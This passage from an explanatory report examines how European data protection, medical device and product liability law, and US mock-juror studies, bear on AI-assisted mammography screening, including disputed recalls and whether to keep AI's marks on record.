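If nobody reads the mammogram, the processing is clearly automated, and the dispute is about whether an all-clear significantly affects a woman. It changes nothing for most women, but it can delay treatment by years for a woman with cancer. Guidance from European data protection authorities lists decisions about access to health services as an example of a significant effect. Having clinicians check only AI's recalls, as Verboom suggested in the Netherlands, would not solve this problem, because the all-clears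 would still be automated.

A programme could still use such a rule if it qualified for an exception. Since mammograms are health data, it would need either the woman's explicit consent or a law that allows the practice for reasons of substantial public interest. The usual legal ground for using health data in medical care does not cover solely automated decisions. The programme would also have to provide safeguards, the obvious one being to let any woman ask for a clinician to read her images. For that to work, it would need to tell women that nobody would otherwise read them.

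### The purpose a manufacturer has stated

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer states a device's "intended purpose" in the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the clinical evaluation. An outside body certifies the device for that purpose, which the manufacturer must support with clinical evidence. If the purpose is to assist a radiologist who reads every mammogram, the certificate does not cover using the software to clear women without a radiologist, however well it performs.

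Vara's newly certified software reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Even if its algorithm were identical to the one in PRAIM, this would be a new purpose, because no clinician would be there to catch a mistake.

The stated purpose also limits what a programme can do with a disagreement. If software is meant only to prompt a clinician, the programme can't treat the software's marks as a second reader's vote. If the instructions describe an independent reader whose disputed cases go to arbitration, a programme that recalled every woman flagged by either reader would be using the software in a way the manufacturer may never have tested. It is usually easier to be more cautious than the instructions require. For example, a programme could buy software certified to clear women without a clinician and still have a clinician read every image.

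How strictly a device's intended purpose binds a hospital depends partly on the country, because the Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers. German rules require hospitals to use devices for their intended purpose. Elsewhere a clinician may have more freedom to depart from it, but will find the decision harder to defend if a patient is harmed. Someone who changes a device's intended purpose can also take on the manufacturer's legal obligations, though it isn't settled whether a hospital does this merely by using the device differently on its own patients. These differences should shrink once Article 26 of the AI Act obliges hospitals to follow the instructions.

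Even when an AI system is certified, national rules such as Germany's can require a screening programme to have two doctors read every mammogram.

### The European screening guideline

The European Commission's non-binding breast screening guideline gives the clearest European advice on disagreements. In the November 2024 version, its expert panel suggests that programmes should not replace double reading with a single AI-supported reading. The panel prefers two readers with AI support, and consensus or arbitration when they disagree. Both recommendations are conditional, and the panel rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

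Programmes in Sweden and Denmark have gone further than this, with many or all mammograms read by only one radiologist. They have a reasonable defence, because the panel made its decision in July 2023, according to the European Commission's *Working groups*, without the final results of the MASAI trial or the London and Aberdeen studies. If the panel reconsidered the question, it would have much better evidence on single reading.

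The guideline also leaves some doubt about Stockholm's routine arrangement. It is single reading if one counts only people, but AI does more there than support the radiologist, and the panel made no separate recommendation on AI as an independent second reader.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports on a new Italian guideline under which AI would replace one of the two radiologists. The president of the Italian mammography screening group told the newspaper that European recommendations had previously given AI a role alongside two radiologists.

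A lawyer could cite the European guideline against a programme that dropped its second reader, as useful evidence of what experts recommended at the time. But the recommendation is conditional and based on very weak evidence, so it can't show on its own that the programme was negligent.

### Product liability when AI misses a cancer

The AI Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive does. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which leaves it unclear whether software is a product. A substantial update to older software could bring it under the new rules.

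Suppose Ruth, from the English example, has her mammogram in Sweden in 2028, with software that came onto the market in 2027. The AI and one radiologist both clear her, and she later develops cancer. She would probably turn first to Sweden's patient insurance, which compensates many avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence. If she or the insurer pursued the manufacturer, the new directive would help in several ways.

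The directive treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud, so Ruth would avoid the uncertainty she faced in England. The manufacturer might argue that a wrong score is just information, citing *VI v KRONE* (2021), in which the CJEU held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. This argument looks weak, because the directive expressly covers software and treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

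As under the English Act, Ruth would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her. If she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for that version of the software, while protecting trade secrets.

A court must presume that the software was defective in any of these situations:

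- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The software breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

The safety requirements include those in device law and will later include Article 14 of the AI Act. If the software hid a warning that a reader needed to judge its result, Ruth could rely on that as a breach. But because legislators postponed Article 14, she can't use it for a mammogram taken before August 2028, and perhaps not for a later one if the software's design hasn't changed.

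In technically complex cases, if Ruth still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its effect after disclosure, the court also presumes it once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The hardest question is what counts as a defect in a system that everybody expects to miss some cancers. When a product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court must take into account any failure to prevent it, and the directive gives a smoke alarm as an example. Ruth's lawyers would argue that cancer-detection software is much the same. The manufacturer would answer that a smoke alarm should go off whenever there is smoke, whereas it had published the share of cancers its software misses. Most courts would probably want more than a single missed tumour, such as proof that the software failed on images from a particular machine.

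Even then, Ruth would have to show that the defect made a difference. Software that worked properly would only have sent her case to a consensus discussion, where radiologists could still have dismissed the flag. If panels in her screening programme recalled as few women with AI-only flags as those in the Stockholm trial did, the manufacturer could use the programme's figures to argue that she probably would not have been recalled anyway. The more often clinicians overrule AI, the harder it becomes to prove that a missing flag caused harm. Ruth's best evidence against this argument would be her own mammogram, if it showed a tumour that a panel would have recognised once AI had marked it.

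The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product helped cause an injury is liable for all of it, even if someone else was also at fault, though it may be able to recover part of the compensation from them afterwards. The hospital's liability is separate. In *Dutrueux* (2011), where a defective heated mattress had burned a patient during surgery, the CJEU held that product liability law did not govern the liability of a hospital that merely uses a product to treat someone.

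If AI had flagged Ruth and a panel had dismissed the flag, the directive would rarely help her, and she would depend on patient insurance or national negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to disputed recalls because the proposal was not meant to cover harm caused by a person's own assessment, such as a panel's decision to dismiss a flag, when AI had only given advice.

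## United States: mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

If Ruth had been screened in the United States and sued over a dismissed flag, a jury might have decided whether the radiologist was negligent. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that few court decisions show how jurors would treat AI's opinion. Researchers have therefore presented invented malpractice cases to people who could serve on a jury.

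### Two missed diagnoses, with and without AI

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 potential jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, also on CT, and the patient died. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

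The researchers randomly assigned the participants in each case to one of five versions of the story. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
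| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When mock jurors weren't told the AI's error rates, the share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher in the brain case and 14 higher in the cancer case if AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed than if no AI was used. When AI had missed it too, the share differed from the no-AI version by an amount that could be chance, so AI's agreement didn't clearly help the radiologist's defence.

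Overruling a correct flag probably looks worse because the flag suggests that the abnormality could be detected. The radiologist also rejected a warning, which makes the miss a choice rather than an oversight. If AI missed the abnormality too, jurors can more easily believe that it was hard to see. Another reason, Bernstein suggested in an interview with AJMC (2026), is that people have "magical thinking about AI" and believe it is more accurate than it is.

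The results from telling participants the error rates partly support this. In the brain case, participants who learned that half of AI's flags were false were no harsher than those who read about no AI. In the cancer case, learning the error rates moved opinion by only six or seven points, which could be chance with about 136 people per version. The researchers suggest the severity of the outcome and the type of disease may explain why the two cases differed.

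The 1% figure may have helped the radiologist partly because it is easy to misread. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and AI flags ten of them along with ten normal scans. Half of its flags are false, and about 1% of the 980 scans it clears contain a bleed. These rates match the ones in the experiment, yet the AI has missed half of the bleeds. A juror who hears "1%" could easily conclude that AI almost never misses a bleed, so this one must have been nearly invisible. The researchers themselves suggest that hearing about AI's errors may make jurors more forgiving of a radiologist's.

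A lawyer defending a mammogram reader could cite a much higher figure than 50%. In the Stockholm trial, about 92% of the women AI flagged were not diagnosed with cancer.

### Reading before AI, then again afterwards

The same group tested the order of reading in a follow-up published in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 282 participants read the brain case, in which AI always flagged the scan correctly. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read twice.

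The 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. A second reading therefore seems to remove most of the legal penalty for disagreeing with AI, even though this radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for taking care.

The two versions differ both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. AJMC (2026) points out that it also doesn't show whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

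The warnings in Germany's PRAIM study already follow this order, and a record of that sequence might help an American defendant. But the order that looks best to jurors may not find the most disease. The veterinary radiologists who decided before seeing AI's result did slightly worse when AI was right. A hurried second look could also satisfy a jury without helping the patient much.

### Would a real court react the same way?

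In both experiments, one radiologist read a CT scan rather than a mammogram, with no colleague or arbitration. This is closer to American screening, which uses a single reader, than to European screening. Jurors might judge a radiologist less harshly if two colleagues had confirmed the decision, or they might conclude that all three had ignored a warning.

The participants also decided alone and online, whereas real jurors deliberate together after hearing expert witnesses argue over whether the abnormality was visible. A competent defence lawyer would surely bring up AI's false alarms. More than half of the participants sided with the patient even when no AI was involved, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages. They judged only the duty of care, not whether the mistake caused the harm.

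Most American malpractice claims settle before a verdict, but jurors' opinions still matter because lawyers base the decision whether to settle partly on what they think a jury would do.

In Europe, juries don't hear most claims. English judges decide negligence claims themselves, Swedish patients can turn to patient insurance, and German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether such experts would be less swayed by AI than laypeople. They asked 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice.

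When AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to follow it. Rejecting it lowered the doctor's rating by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale among both the American laypeople and the German physicians. The physicians were more lenient overall, but AI's advice influenced them about as much. When AI recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice made no meaningful difference in any group.

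It is unclear which of these results applies to screening. A doctor who rejects a standard dose is departing from usual practice as well as overruling AI, whereas a reader who dismisses a flag is sending a woman back to routine screening, as happens to most women. If a court saw that as ordinary practice, the result for non-standard advice would be more relevant, and overruling AI might carry no penalty. The German physicians also worked at academic hospitals and may have had less experience of court cases than court-appointed experts.

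### Do radiologists recall more women to protect themselves?

A radiologist will seldom be sued for recalling a healthy woman, but might be for dismissing a correct AI flag. Baird told Penn State that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and extra tests as a result. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein shares this worry about "defensive medicine".

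A simple model gives an idea of how strong the incentive is. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged woman has cancer and $q$ the chance that the radiologist would lose a claim after missing it. Let $D$ be the cost of losing and $c$ the cost to the radiologist of a needless recall. A radiologist who cared only about self-protection would recall her if

$$p > \frac{c}{qD}$$

If a correct AI flag raises $q$ from 56.3% to 72.9%, as in the brain case, the threshold falls by 23%. A radiologist who used to recall women with at least a 2% chance of cancer would now recall them at about 1.5%. This change is fairly modest, but it would be larger if a recorded flag also made women more likely to sue. A flag is also evidence of cancer and raises $p$, so extra recalls after a practice introduces AI aren't necessarily defensive.

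The best experimental evidence for defensive behaviour comes from a small study. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. In three sessions they saw results that the researchers had made up and attributed to AI. The researchers told them before one of these sessions that the AI results would not be saved, and before the other two that the results would be kept on file.

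On eight X-rays of patients without cancer that "AI" wrongly called abnormal, the radiologists ordered needless follow-up 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they believed the AI results would be deleted, and 86.0% when they believed the results would be kept. Most of the increase therefore came from seeing a wrong AI result, whether or not they expected it to be kept. The difference between the two AI conditions is statistically significant, but the analysis covered only five radiologists, so it amounts to about two readings out of 40.

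The radiologists also missed more of the cancers that "AI" had wrongly cleared when the results were kept (33.0% against 26.7%), though this difference could be chance. If the effect is real, the radiologists were siding with the stored result rather than ordering extra tests to be safe. A stored all-clear might then discourage a reader from acting on a correct suspicion. None of the radiologists risked a real lawsuit, so the effect could be stronger in practice.

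Some evidence from Britain counts against defensive behaviour. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray AI in the NHS, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. Aberdeen's senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI-only flags they reviewed. But NHS employers pay the damages, so these clinicians have less to fear than American clinicians do.

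American breast radiologists worry about lawsuits. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, cite a survey in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. That fear gives them a motive to recall more women because of AI, but the survey doesn't show that they do. A fairly direct test would compare recall rates at practices that store AI's marks with rates at practices that delete them.

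In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. The liability protection might do little for a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag, because the product worked. Disclosure could help more, since the mock jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates.

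### Whether to keep AI's marks in the record

Radiologists had the same argument over computer-aided detection, the older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2013, the radiologist Eliot Siegel warned that a practice could find it hard to explain in court why it had thrown away information it used to make a diagnosis (Ridley, *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*). Another speaker, quoted by AuntMinnie, thought that saving only some of the marks would also look bad.

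Three American breast radiologists disagreed again about whether to save AI results in October 2026, on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026). Manisha Bahl and her colleagues do not save the output of an AI tool they use for breast ultrasound. The tool doesn't look at earlier scans, so it may recommend a biopsy of a lump that Bahl knows has been stable for a year. If they saved every result, she said, they would have to explain each disagreement in their reports, which "felt unnecessary". They also thought the tool's marks might confuse patients. Bahl said the right choice could vary from tool to tool.

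Amy Patel's practice does save the marks, to audit how the software affects its work. Wendie Berg also favours keeping them, and pointed out that the software changes quickly. A later version may give a different result on the same images, and a practice that hasn't saved the original result can't prove what it was. In a lawsuit, a patient's lawyer could run a newer system on an old mammogram and produce a flag that the radiologist never saw.

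European radiologists have similar fears, and at a congress in March 2026 some wondered whether a recorded disagreement could be used against them (Carey 2026, *ECR*). Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and NHS consultant, answered that trends matter more than single cases. If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the problem is probably the AI, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, added that somebody has to check what radiologists reject, because otherwise the stored disagreements are more useful to lawyers than to patients.

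US professional guidance leaves the decision to each practice. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says practices should have a policy on retaining AI results and should consider whether radiologists should report their disagreements with AI. It notes that some states may require radiologists to report AI's output. It also says practices may track how often radiologists override AI. It warns against treating its guidance as a legal standard of care.

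A 2026 consultation draft from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, is firmer. It would require software to send its findings to the image archive, along with its sensitivity and specificity. Storing error rates with the flag is a good idea, but these are the wrong ones for a jury, because a specificity of 90% sounds as if the AI's flags are right nine times out of ten. If one woman in 100 has cancer, more than nine in ten flags are false at that specificity.

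The case for keeping the marks is stronger, at least in screening. A programme can't find out which dismissed flags were cancers unless it has stored them. Recorded reasons like those in Aberdeen can also protect the reader, and one like Bahl's stable lump would help in court.

Her objection about time is still serious. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists now write a statement each time they overrule a false flag, which slows them down and makes them resentful. Choosing a reason from a short list would be quicker. At 15 seconds each, choosing reasons for Aberdeen's 1,290 dismissals would have taken a little over five hours.

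The audit record can be separate from the report a woman receives. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* covers a randomised survey in which patients trusted a mammography report less when it showed that AI and the radiologist disagreed, and recommends explaining AI's limitations alongside the result. A practice could keep the marks and reasons in its own system and explain them to any woman who asks, but it should assume that her lawyer could also obtain them.
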